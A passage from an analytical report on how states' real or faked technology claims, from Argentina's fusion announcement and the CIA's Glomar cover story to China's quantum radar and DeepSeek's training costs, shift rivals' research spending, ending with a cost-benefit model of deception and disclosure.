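Perón's announcement was useful to Spitzer whether or not he believed it, because it made him think about a problem, and he then relied on his own physics. A state that announces a fake breakthrough can't stop scientists elsewhere from asking how they would do it themselves, and some will find a better way than the fake one.

Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had already proposed a magnetic fusion reactor in 1950, so Richter's announcement could only speed up Soviet work. Soviet participants later recalled that the news from Argentina helped to hurry a decision, and Stalin approved a programme in May 1951. But *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (2001) identifies the determination not to fall behind in the most powerful weapons as the main stimulus in both countries. Progress with hydrogen bombs also gave physicists confidence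 that they could soon build a reactor. Both countries would therefore probably have started fusion programmes within a few years without Richter.

They were far too optimistic, and fusion research absorbed public money for decades without producing a commercial power station. The research was sound and its difficulties were real, though a cynic could call it a successful diversion. By contrast, a competent physicist could rule out Richter's arc with rough calculations.

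### A mining ship that was not mining

In the 1970s, the CIA misled the seabed mining industry while trying to hide a salvage mission from the Soviet Union. It wanted to raise the K-129, a Soviet missile submarine that had sunk in the Pacific in 1968. The CIA's *Manganese Nodule Encased in Lucite* explains the cover story, which was that the billionaire Howard Hughes owned the recovery ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, and planned to mine manganese nodules, metal-rich lumps on the deep ocean floor. The ship sailed on its real mission on 20 June 1974.

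HuffPost's *The CIA and the Sea* reports that planners had considered other cover stories, including a hunt for Spanish galleons full of gold, which the CIA rejected because it might attract too much attention. Marine Technology Magazine (2025) points out that Hughes was a good choice of owner because his company had no shareholders and he was known for secrecy and strange investments. An outsider who found the project commercially odd would have attributed that to Hughes.

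The CIA then supplied evidence that seabed mining was a good business. It planted articles in the press, according to HuffPost. Southern Fried Science's *The Glomar Explorer* adds that the agency paid for research into whether such mining could make money. It also hosted workshops and scientific meetings through intermediaries, and Soviet scientists attended some of them. A mining executive who read the articles, went to a meeting and then heard that Hughes was building a huge ship might have counted these as three separate reasons to invest, though the CIA was behind all of them.

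Several later accounts credit the operation with much larger effects. WWNO's *The Trojan Seahorse* (2025) says the operation accidentally started a new industry, and Gizmodo quotes the view that the cover story established a line of research on nodules.

The historian Mats Ingulstad is more cautious, arguing in Norwegian SciTech News' *Strange bedfellows* that the CIA adopted an idea that already looked increasingly feasible. Kennecott, a copper producer that feared Chile would nationalise its mines, had been looking into seabed mining for several years, and Reynolds Metals was interested too. According to Marine Technology Magazine, companies were also already exploring for nodules. The CIA needed a business that outsiders would find believable, so it naturally picked one that real companies were entering. Those companies would have spent some money on nodules without encouragement from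 Hughes.

The Glomar Explorer later took part in real mining research. In 1979, a company called Ocean Minerals used the ship, which the American government had paid for, to test a nodule collector in the Pacific (National Oceanography Centre, 2026). This is not strong evidence that the deception worked, because newspapers had exposed the submarine mission in 1975 and the company went ahead knowing that the original venture was a sham.

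The cover story most likely encouraged investment that had begun for other reasons, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those other reasons. The operation still shows how a deception can affect people its planners were not trying to fool. In AI, a false claim aimed at a foreign ministry could likewise persuade companies in friendly countries to spend money on the wrong method.

### China's quantum radar

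In September 2016, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, announced that it had tested a quantum radar at a range of 100 kilometres. Popular Science's *China Says It Has Quantum Radar* explained that such a radar could in theory detect stealth aircraft from a long way off. A study from the previous year had put the maximum range at less than 7 miles, or about 11 kilometres, according to Stockton's *Quantum Radar* (2019).

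The usual design produces pairs of entangled photons (particles of light or microwaves), whose properties match more closely than those of ordinary particles can. The radar sends one photon of each pair towards the target and keeps the other. The operator compares any returning signal with the stored photon to tell a faint echo from background noise.

*The short weird life—and potential afterlife—of quantum radar* (2020) traces quantum radar to a 2008 proposal by Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That year, Lloyd and his colleagues repeated his calculation for the kind of entangled light that laboratories can make, and found that the signal was only four times clearer than with an ordinary laser. Radar range grows with the fourth root of this improvement, so a fourfold gain would extend it by about 40 percent, enough for a radar that could detect a stealth aircraft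 at 21 miles to detect it at about 30.

Even this gain requires very weak pulses, because the quantum advantage fades when a pulse contains many photons. An ordinary radar can get the same improvement by using more power. The quantum radar also has to preserve the stored photons until the echo returns, which takes about two thirds of a millisecond for a target 100 kilometres away. By 2020 nobody had stored microwave pulses and then measured them together with the echo in the way the theory required.

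Because CETC gave no supporting details, Lloyd concluded that it had not demonstrated what it claimed. Some Chinese researchers outside the project also had doubts, and one told the South China Morning Post that the result might be a "mathematical illusion". CETC displayed a prototype at the Zhuhai air show in 2018, but a static display could not show what the radar was able to detect.

Western governments still took an interest in the Chinese reports. Christopher Wilson, a physicist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, said he began working on quantum radar because government officials asked him whether the reports were real. In 2019 his group used entangled microwaves to detect an object inside a refrigerated chamber. A group in Austria later detected one at room temperature, but an ordinary system could match both results.

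When the Government of Canada (2018) announced a C$2.7 million contract for the Waterloo institute, it said it wanted radar that could cope with solar storms in the Arctic and detect stealth aircraft, and it did not mention China. In AFCEA's *Canada Looks to Unmask Stealth in the Arctic*, Jonathan Baugh, another Waterloo physicist, also named polar interference as the main reason for the project. The money came from a call for proposals in 2016, the year of CETC's announcement, and was about 2 percent of a C$133 million surveillance research programme.

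Official reviewers were mostly discouraging. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in *Applications of Quantum Technologies* (2019) that quantum radar "will not provide upgraded capability to DoD", though it saw some promise in using entangled light for imaging. *Quantum Radar Is Stealth Radar* (Hill, 2022) reports that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory saw no potential for detecting anything more than 10 kilometres away at radio frequencies, and calculated that processing a single returning pulse could take up to three years. A Swedish defence agency, however, thought quantum radar might outperform ordinary radar after enough research.

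Hill, a Canadian naval officer writing as a student at a military college, acknowledged that nobody had independently verified the Chinese claim. He still called China's quantum investments a wake-up call and recommended more funding. His paper did not set a budget, but it shows how people can still use an unverified claim to argue for more funding, even years after experts have questioned it.

Wilson's account is the best evidence that CETC's announcement prompted Western research, but it covers only one scientist's work and doesn't show that Canada would have refused the contract without the announcement. Western groups had already been working on the idea since 2008. The announcement probably drew extra attention and some money to quantum radar, but the C$2.7 million is the only sum that can be traced even loosely to it. Asking a university group to check was also a cheap way for Canada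 to avoid a much larger mistake.

Fabrice Boust, a radar specialist at the French aerospace agency ONERA, suspects that CETC announced its quantum radar as a deliberate provocation. He is convinced that the radar didn't work at the time, "But they knew they would get a reaction." This is an informed guess about motive, and other evidence suggests that the project was sincere but exaggerated. *Disruption Under the Radar*, an analysis of Chinese quantum sensing, found papers on quantum radar by the same CETC group dating to at least 2014. SlashGear's *China Is Attempting To Mass Produce 'World-First' Quantum Radars* reports that in October 2025 a Chinese research centre began mass-producing single-photon detectors that might one day be useful in a quantum radar, which China still did not have. Even if CETC wanted to make other countries spend more on quantum radar, China was also spending its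 own money on the technology.

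## Disputed claims about AI progress in 2025 and 2026, and what spending did next

CETC's radar announcement probably shifted at most a few million dollars of foreign research spending. In January 2025, news about a cheap Chinese AI model cut one American company's market value by nearly $593 billion in a day. The news also led to an accusation that someone in China had tried to slow American investment in AI, much as the imaginary Country A might.

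### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million, including $5.328 million for pre-training. It assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, and training took 2.788 million chip-hours. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules.

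The calculation covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that it had left out earlier research and experiments. The calculation also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips.

The number drew little public attention until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons through problems step by step. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day, according to Al Jazeera's *China’s DeepSeek faces questions over claims after shaking up global tech*.

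Some journalists compared the $5.6 million with much larger American sums. Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models*, for instance, described V3 as a rival to American models that had cost billions. But final training runs in America also cost far less than billions. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, which would make DeepSeek several times cheaper rather than several hundred times cheaper.

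Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons company Anduril, accused DeepSeek's parent company, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, of pushing a "bogus" cost figure "to slow investment in American AI startups", according to IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Accuses DeepSeek Of Lying About AI Model Costs*. He said the fund also wanted to profit from bets against companies such as Nvidia and to hide its evasion of sanctions.

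David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a milder complaint, calling the widely reported number "highly misleading" because it excluded research and equipment. The investor Gavin Baker objected to people who gave $6 million as the price of R1, and pointed out that DeepSeek itself had listed what the figure left out (Fortune, 2025).

The critics and DeepSeek were mostly talking about different costs:

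| Amount | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Renting chips for V3's final training |
| $294,000 | DeepSeek, September 2025 | The further training that turned V3 into R1 |
| About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues | All the servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer |
| $944 million | Patel and colleagues | Operating those servers |

Several outsiders checked whether V3's final training could have cost so little. Epoch AI multiplied DeepSeek's 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens (words or parts of words) by its 14.8 trillion training tokens and got 2.66 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million. This calculation shows only that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another.

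A better test is whether the chips could have done the work in the time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

The technology newsletter Stratechery put the combined top speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips at 3.97 billion billion calculations a second. At that speed, training would have taken less than ten days. DeepSeek's figures imply that it took about 55 days, so the chips needed to average less than a fifth of their top speed, which is easy to believe.

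*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and gets 2.5 million hours, slightly less than DeepSeek reported. These checks still rely on DeepSeek's own account of how much training data it used, although anyone can download the model and confirm its size. The cost of Olmo 3, a smaller open model, makes DeepSeek's figure look less strange. *Olmo 3* (2025) calculates that training the model would cost $2.75 million at the same $2 an hour. Its developers preferred to report how long the training took, because they thought this better represented the resources required.

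In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the paper's supplementary material gave the cost of R1 for the first time, as $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek did not disclose R1's compute because doing so would reveal how many chips it had. If the $294,000 figure is right, the omission hid very little compute. But the figure comes from DeepSeek itself, and peer reviewers do not audit a company's computers.

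Estimates of DeepSeek's chip supply are much less certain. Patel and colleagues thought it had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They thought about 10,000 of these were H100s, which no Chinese company could legally buy. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Stratechery guessed that Wang had misread a post by Patel about "Hopper" chips, in which case he would have mistaken a mostly legal stockpile for an illegal one.

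DeepSeek had a motive to hide any H100s, because disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of American law. However, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. Many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make most sense on chips with slow connections. This doesn't rule out that it used H100s as well.

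CSIS concluded that DeepSeek had not been deceptive about the $5.6 million, since it said what the number covered. CSIS also called the theory that DeepSeek had fabricated its results for propaganda "simply false", because researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of them. DeepSeek still bears some blame, because it said in its report's summary that "full training" took "only" 2.788 million hours and did not list what that figure excluded until several pages later. A reader who stopped at the summary could easily have been misled.

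But a company that wanted to deceive investors would probably not have printed the correction in the same document. DeepSeek also published the number a month before the market reacted. Proving Luckey's accusation would require evidence of intent, such as trading records or internal messages. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin writes that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If he is right, a state plan is unlikely.

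*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), an announcement from the House Select Committee on China, calls DeepSeek's product a weapon of the Chinese Communist Party. It alleges that the product sends users' data to China and unlawfully learned from American models, but it does not accuse DeepSeek of faking its costs. The best explanation is that DeepSeek published a plausible and favorable cost figure with a narrow scope, and that other people then made invalid comparisons with it.

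### Nvidia's fall and the spending that followed

The fall in Nvidia's shares is good evidence that the news about DeepSeek convinced many investors that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. But share prices don't measure research spending, and Nvidia recovered most of its loss within weeks.

Spending on data centres rose. After DeepSeek's release, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50 percent more in 2025 than in 2024, already a record year, according to CSIS. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the same four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) that year, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025.

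The figures can't show whether DeepSeek's claim slowed American investment, increased it, or had no effect, because nobody knows what the four companies would have planned to spend without it. They planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. For example, if they would otherwise have planned $800 billion, the claim cut their plans by $75 billion, but if they would have planned $650 billion, it raised them by the same amount.

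There is good reason to think that cheaper AI could raise spending. Economists call it Jevons' paradox when something becomes more efficient to use and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. If the cost of answering a question falls by 80 percent and people ask ten times as many, total spending doubles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a related argument that companies put any savings on training into building smarter models. Patel and colleagues thought people were overusing the paradox, but considered it closer to the truth than the idea that the world had too many chips.

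CSIS says rental prices for H100s on Amazon's cloud service jumped soon after DeepSeek's release, as customers rushed to use its models. The short delay makes DeepSeek a more likely cause of this rise than of the budgets companies set a year later.

Luckey's accusation was about start-ups, whose funding could have fallen while Microsoft and Google kept building. Totals for four giant companies would not show such a fall. American AI start-ups had raised a record $97 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The giants' capital spending is also a poor measure of research, since they use many of their data centres to serve customers.

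DeepSeek's plans do not suggest that it thought cheap training had made big budgets unnecessary. It closed its first round of outside investment in June 2026 with $7 billion, and within weeks it was seeking at least 10 billion yuan more, partly to buy computing capacity (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

### Huawei's chips and American export rules

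Claims about Chinese AI chips matter most for US export policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the case for doing so depends partly on how well China could manage without them.

Huawei is the main Chinese designer of AI chips. In February 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried about the lack of advanced Chinese chips after recent breakthroughs. CSIS reports that Ren also described a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the whole chip industry by 2028. A Chinese state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and Huawei had joined forces and that breaking through American restrictions was "not impossible".

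CSIS advised American policymakers to take Ren's forecast seriously, but it also reported a low yield for Huawei's chips. In an extract reposted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, CSIS estimated that each silicon wafer held about 80 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, and a source said that only about 16 of them worked fully. Huawei would therefore need five times as many wafers as a factory with no defects to get the same number of working chips. These figures date from early 2025, and yields usually improve with practice. Still, later estimates of Huawei's maximum production from Epoch AI and CFR also put it far behind Nvidia.

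In the leaked transcript that Tech Buzz China examined, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly also spoke of China's dependence on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. Bloomberg has not verified the transcript. If it is genuine, his remarks deserve some weight, because a founder raising money gains little by telling investors that his country is behind. But he might have wanted to explain why he needed so much money for chips.

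The leak did affect an investment. Fan and Li report that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. DeepSeek made that decision itself, without the loss of investor confidence that a deceiver would expect.

Americans have used Huawei's progress to argue for opposite policies. One argument is that if Huawei can soon supply China, export controls cost Nvidia sales and gain the United States little. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, having disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year after the first controls, though not all of that was for AI chips. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, then dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied personally. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he argued that it was better for China to depend on American designs than to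 do without them. Former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep".

But a strong Huawei is also an argument for tighter rules. CSIS wants the United States to stop Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from building a serious alternative to Nvidia, which means restricting chipmaking machines. A Chinese government that exaggerated Huawei's abilities might therefore get more Nvidia chips but fewer chipmaking machines. Exaggeration is a risky way to influence the rule because it would be hard to predict which effect would matter more.

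A change in the rule could affect American research even if nobody's budget changed. CSIS says Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each chip sold to China was one that a customer elsewhere, usually an American company, did not get. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the controls, says easing them would raise chip prices for American companies. If prices rose by 10 percent, a laboratory with a fixed chip budget could buy about 9 percent fewer chips.

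So far, relaxing the rules has had less effect than either side expected. The United States later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, but China made its companies seek permission to buy it. Graylin, citing remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, wrote in 2026 that Nvidia had apparently sold none in China. He thinks China is slowing its own laboratories. Chinese leaders may believe what Ren told them and expect to manage without Nvidia. If he was too optimistic, his assurances may be hurting China itself. Or the leaders may know that Huawei's chips are worse and want to guarantee the company customers anyway.

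The clearest deception in the chip trade is by smugglers. CSIS describes a 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other servers. Inspectors would then have counted machines that were no longer there. This hid China's computing power from the United States, but the smugglers did it so they could keep shipping chips, and nobody has connected it to American research budgets.

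### Is China racing to build AGI?

Americans have made many of the claims about China's ambition to build AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found nothing in the commission's 793-page report to support this claim. It also found basic errors in the report, such as calling OpenAI a model.

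Companies had been making similar claims for years. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker first reported this story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it as part of a longer argument that technology companies oversold the threat from China.

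The companies wanted different policies. Scale AI and Palantir wanted more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American technology could let Chinese companies get ahead. Anthropic used the danger from China to argue for stricter export controls, while Nvidia said that America would win by sharing its technology. Because companies used competition with China to argue for both stricter and looser controls, the argument probably does more to attract attention than to settle the question.

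None of this proves deception, since people can profit from describing a threat they believe in. Transformer accepts that some of those who warn about China are sincere, and the official who thought Altman was making a sales pitch was giving an opinion about his motives.

China's published plans give little evidence that the state is racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. A government could leave a secret project out of its public plans, but a serious attempt to build AGI with current methods would probably need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Transformer found no concerted move to centralise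 China's compute.

Those who take the threat more seriously look at what Chinese companies do. Liang has told investors that DeepSeek is pursuing AGI, and the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund is one of its investors. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) lists further state support. He writes that China has paid up to half the electricity costs of large AI data centres, tried to link data centres into a national network and taken away the passports of DeepSeek researchers. He calls these early steps towards nationalising the industry.

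Mahmood and Transformer disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with state help, but there is little public evidence that the state has combined them into a single project. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts US compute at about ten times China's. These figures make it unlikely that China is ahead in a secret race, though they do not show what its leaders want.

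Talk of an AI race has probably increased some spending. Transformer notes that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though the war in Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT could also explain part of that rise. The 2024 request equals about a quarter of one percent of what the four technology giants planned to spend in 2026, so a claim that led the Pentagon to double its AI budget would hardly change the national total. Private investors may have reacted more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential essay in 2024 warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

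Some critics think Americans have misdirected themselves. Graylin compares AI development to a hunt in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together. In this comparison, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, on its own, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI into factories and hospitals. Jan Krikke argues in Asia Times that AGI has no agreed definition and that American policy should pay more attention to spreading the tools that already exist. A contributor to Lawfare argues that AI, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line.

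If Graylin and Krikke are right, belief in an AGI race has shifted American money towards a less useful goal. Neither suggests that China planted that belief. It is still too early to call the goal a dead end, because the companies pursuing it keep producing more capable models, which they can sell whether or not they ever reach AGI.

Doug Kelly claimed in 2026 that China was using propaganda to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, which would be an attempt to make a rival spend too little rather than too much. Kelly heads the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, which builds data centres. Americans also have their own reasons to object to data centres, such as the cost of electricity. Kelly's claim would need evidence that a campaign existed and that it changed somebody's mind.

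### How far behind is China?

How much a government spends to stay ahead may depend on how close it thinks its rival is. Recent estimates of China's lag range from two months to eight:

| Estimated lag | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 months | Graylin | The best Chinese and American models in general |
| About 4 months | Epoch AI | The best open models with the best of any kind |
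| 4 to 7 months | UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models with the best closed models on cyber tasks |
| About 7 months | Mahmood | The best Chinese and American models |
| About 8 months | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, an older model of similar ability |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and models. Open models are a poor proxy for China's models, since some Chinese models are closed and some open models come from other countries. None of the estimates include unreleased models.

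A Chinese company seeking investors and an American company seeking government help to stay ahead would both like the gap between the two countries' AI to look small. When rivals benefit from the same exaggeration, outsiders can't rely on one to correct the other. This makes the government testers more useful, although they have interests of their own.

The sharpest dispute is over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In April 2025 the House committee concluded that DeepSeek had probably used unlawful distillation, citing testimony from OpenAI. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI alleged DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails" to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, but it was also best placed to see what DeepSeek's employees did with its models.

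Anthropic's later accusation covered more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Mahmood, the Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, so the other developers together accounted for roughly 3 million.

DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves to users as ChatGPT, which CSIS considers quite strong evidence of distillation. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, which already contained a great deal of AI-written text. A model could learn to call itself ChatGPT from such text without deliberate distillation.

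Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 was trained without OpenAI examples. But other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's training method, and their results suggested that it was good enough to work without them. These results are evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy OpenAI's reasoning, but they don't establish whether it did.

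Mahmood thinks distillation explains most of China's success. He argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, and that this steady delay looks like the time it takes to distil a new American model and release the result. Without distillation, he says, the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

A steady lag is weak evidence for his argument. If two countries improve at the same speed, the one that starts seven months behind will stay seven months behind, whatever the reason for its progress. Chinese developers could also keep a steady distance by reading American papers, hiring experienced staff or figuring out for themselves how a new kind of model must work. Graylin disputes that the lag has been steady. He says it was once 12 to 14 months and has narrowed to two or three.

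Graylin also thinks Chinese research is too strong for theft to explain. Researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. He adds that American laboratories distil each other's models too, and that the American company Cursor built one of its coding models on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. But excellent researchers can also copy, and the number of papers a country publishes doesn't show where a particular model got its abilities.

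The September 2026 accusation by the FBI and two other agencies was also about distillation. The agencies alleged that Chinese developers had taken real abilities from American models, not that they had faked abilities.

The dispute over distillation could still affect American companies' budgets. If distillation explains most of China's progress, they could widen their lead by spending more on catching fraudulent accounts, which is much cheaper than building another data centre. If it explains little, they would gain almost nothing from this and would have to rely on research and chips. They are already trying to block distillation, which may eventually test the two views. If they succeed, Mahmood's view implies that China's lag should grow within months, while Graylin's implies that it should barely change. The result would be clear only if China's supply of chips stayed about the same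 in the meantime.

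## Weighing deception against leakage, exposure and other costs

Companies that try to block distillation are worried about how much rivals can learn from the answers they sell. A state that wants to mislead a rival has a similar worry, because a convincing signal usually contains something true. It also has to consider what happens if the rival finds out, and who else the signal will fool. A simple account puts these together:

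Expected gain = *p* × *V* − *L* − *e* × *C* − *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival believes the signal and moves its money, and *V* is the value of that move to the deceiver. *L* is the value of the true information the deceiver gives away. *C* is what the deceiver loses if exposed, and *e* is the chance of exposure. *H* is the harm to the deceiver's own side, including the money and staff the deception ties up.

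Suppose that diverting Country B's money is worth $10 billion to Country A and has a 24 percent chance of working, so the expected benefit is $2.4 billion. Giving away true information costs Country A $0.5 billion, and other harm costs it $0.6 billion. It also faces a 40 percent chance of an exposure that would cost $2 billion, which adds an expected $0.8 billion. The total expected cost is $1.9 billion, leaving an expected net gain of $0.5 billion. If the chance of success fell below 19 percent, Country A would do better not to attempt the deception.

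Country A suffers leakage and harm to its own side even if Country B ignores the signal. The terms also affect one another. More feed material makes the signal more believable, which raises *p*, but it also raises *L*. Success can raise *e*, since the more Country B spends on simulated worlds, the sooner it learns that they don't work. But Country B might conclude that Country A had made an honest mistake. A forged document would rule out that explanation, so exposing it would do more damage.

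Keeping the secret also costs money. Mahnken reports that secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2 bomber, because Northrop needed extra staff, separate computer networks and secure buildings. Even so, an engineer at another contractor, Hughes, sold the Soviet Union information about the bomber's radar. Country A would need similar precautions to stop its researchers from revealing that the simulated worlds had failed.

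### Which secrets a state can afford to show

Some military capabilities stop working once the enemy knows about them. A cyberattack fails if the enemy fixes the flaw it exploits, whereas a new tank remains useful after the enemy has seen it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) propose deciding whether to reveal such a capability by asking how unique it is, meaning whether the state has another way to do the same job, and how well the enemy could respond.

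| | Rival could respond easily | Rival would respond slowly or badly |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Hide it, as with CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command | Unclear |
| State has substitutes | Unclear | Reveal it, as when the United States released intercepted Soviet air defence messages after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 |

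The best choice can change over time. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast, Austin Long describes how the United States hid its ability to find Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. It had few other sources of warning of a major war, and it expected the Soviet Union to respond quickly if it learned of this ability. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them.

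By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of this ability and believed that Soviet industry would struggle to build quieter submarines. Admirals began discussing it openly, including in testimony to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American industrial capability that was too high to climb. This was an attempt to discourage a rival with true information. Long thinks it was fairly effective, but he doesn't say how it affected Soviet budgets.

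For AI, the answers to the two questions favour revealing buildings over ideas. A rival needs years to match a chip factory, but it may be able to copy a training trick in weeks if it already has the chips. However, large buildings make poor feed material because a rival can usually see them anyway, and the secrets that would earn Country B's trust are mostly ones it could use quickly.

Green and Long suggest getting round this problem by showing what a capability does while misleading the rival about how it works. They think the United States did this with stealth, and cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a working Soviet system to counter it. The engineering difficulties could explain that equally well. In *Article Review 145*, a review of their work, Holmes (2020) similarly suggests that a navy could reveal that it can hit ships from a certain distance but keep the missile's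 technical data secret.

Hiding the mechanism may protect much less in AI, because knowing that a method works can give a rival most of what it needs to reproduce it. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI's secrecy did not delay a rival for long, whether or not DeepSeek copied any of OpenAI's outputs.

Leaking which idea works can save a rival more money than a successful deception wastes. Suppose, hypothetically, that Country B has ten equally promising ideas for a training method, only one of which works, and that each costs $1 billion to test at full scale. If it tests them in random order, it will spend $5.5 billion on average to find the one that works. If it learns which idea worked for Country A, it will spend only $1 billion, saving $4.5 billion on average even without Country A's code. If Country A instead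 tricks it into testing a bad idea first, it will spend $6 billion on average, $0.5 billion more than without the deception.

In this example, one true hint helps Country B as much as nine false ones hurt it. A false hint would do more damage if the bad idea passed its first tests, as the nerve agent GJ might have. Even so, a deceiver should be very reluctant to gain trust by revealing a true result about which methods work.

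### Mahnken's five criteria

Mahnken gives five criteria for deciding whether to reveal a capability. He had weapons in mind, and each criterion raises a difficulty when applied to AI research.

| Criterion | Favours revealing | Difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| How important the rival thinks the capability is | The rival fears it would upset the military balance | Most governments already think AI is important, so a new claim may raise the whole budget |
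| How the rival's bureaucracy will respond | The news would confuse or divide it | Companies do much of the spending and may respond differently |
| How fast the rival can counter the capability | It would need a long time | A rival can copy some software within weeks |
| How much effort countering it would take | It would be expensive | Much of the money buys chips that the rival can use for something else |
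| How easily the revealing state can take the next step | It has follow-on capabilities ready | A leading developer may have a better model soon, but a laggard may not |

The third and fourth criteria depend on a difference between weapons and AI. A country that learns of a new bomber usually builds defences, which only counter the threat. A Soviet radar designed to detect stealth aircraft, for example, did not give the Soviet Union a stealth aircraft. A laboratory that learns of a new AI model usually tries to build one as good, and its spending gets it a product to sell and a starting point for its next model. Revealing a real AI capability is therefore a worse way to impose costs on a rival than revealing a real bomber.

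The fifth criterion favours whoever is ahead. A developer that expects to replace its best model in three months loses little by showing how the current one works, while a developer with nothing better on the way would give away its only advantage.

In a shorter article, Mahnken warns that the risks and drawbacks of disclosure are likely to weigh more heavily than the benefits, which are hypothetical. Because officials know which secret they would lose but can only guess how the rival would respond, they may be too cautious about disclosure in general. That bias is reasonable when they plan to lie, since the benefit then depends on the rival making a mistake.

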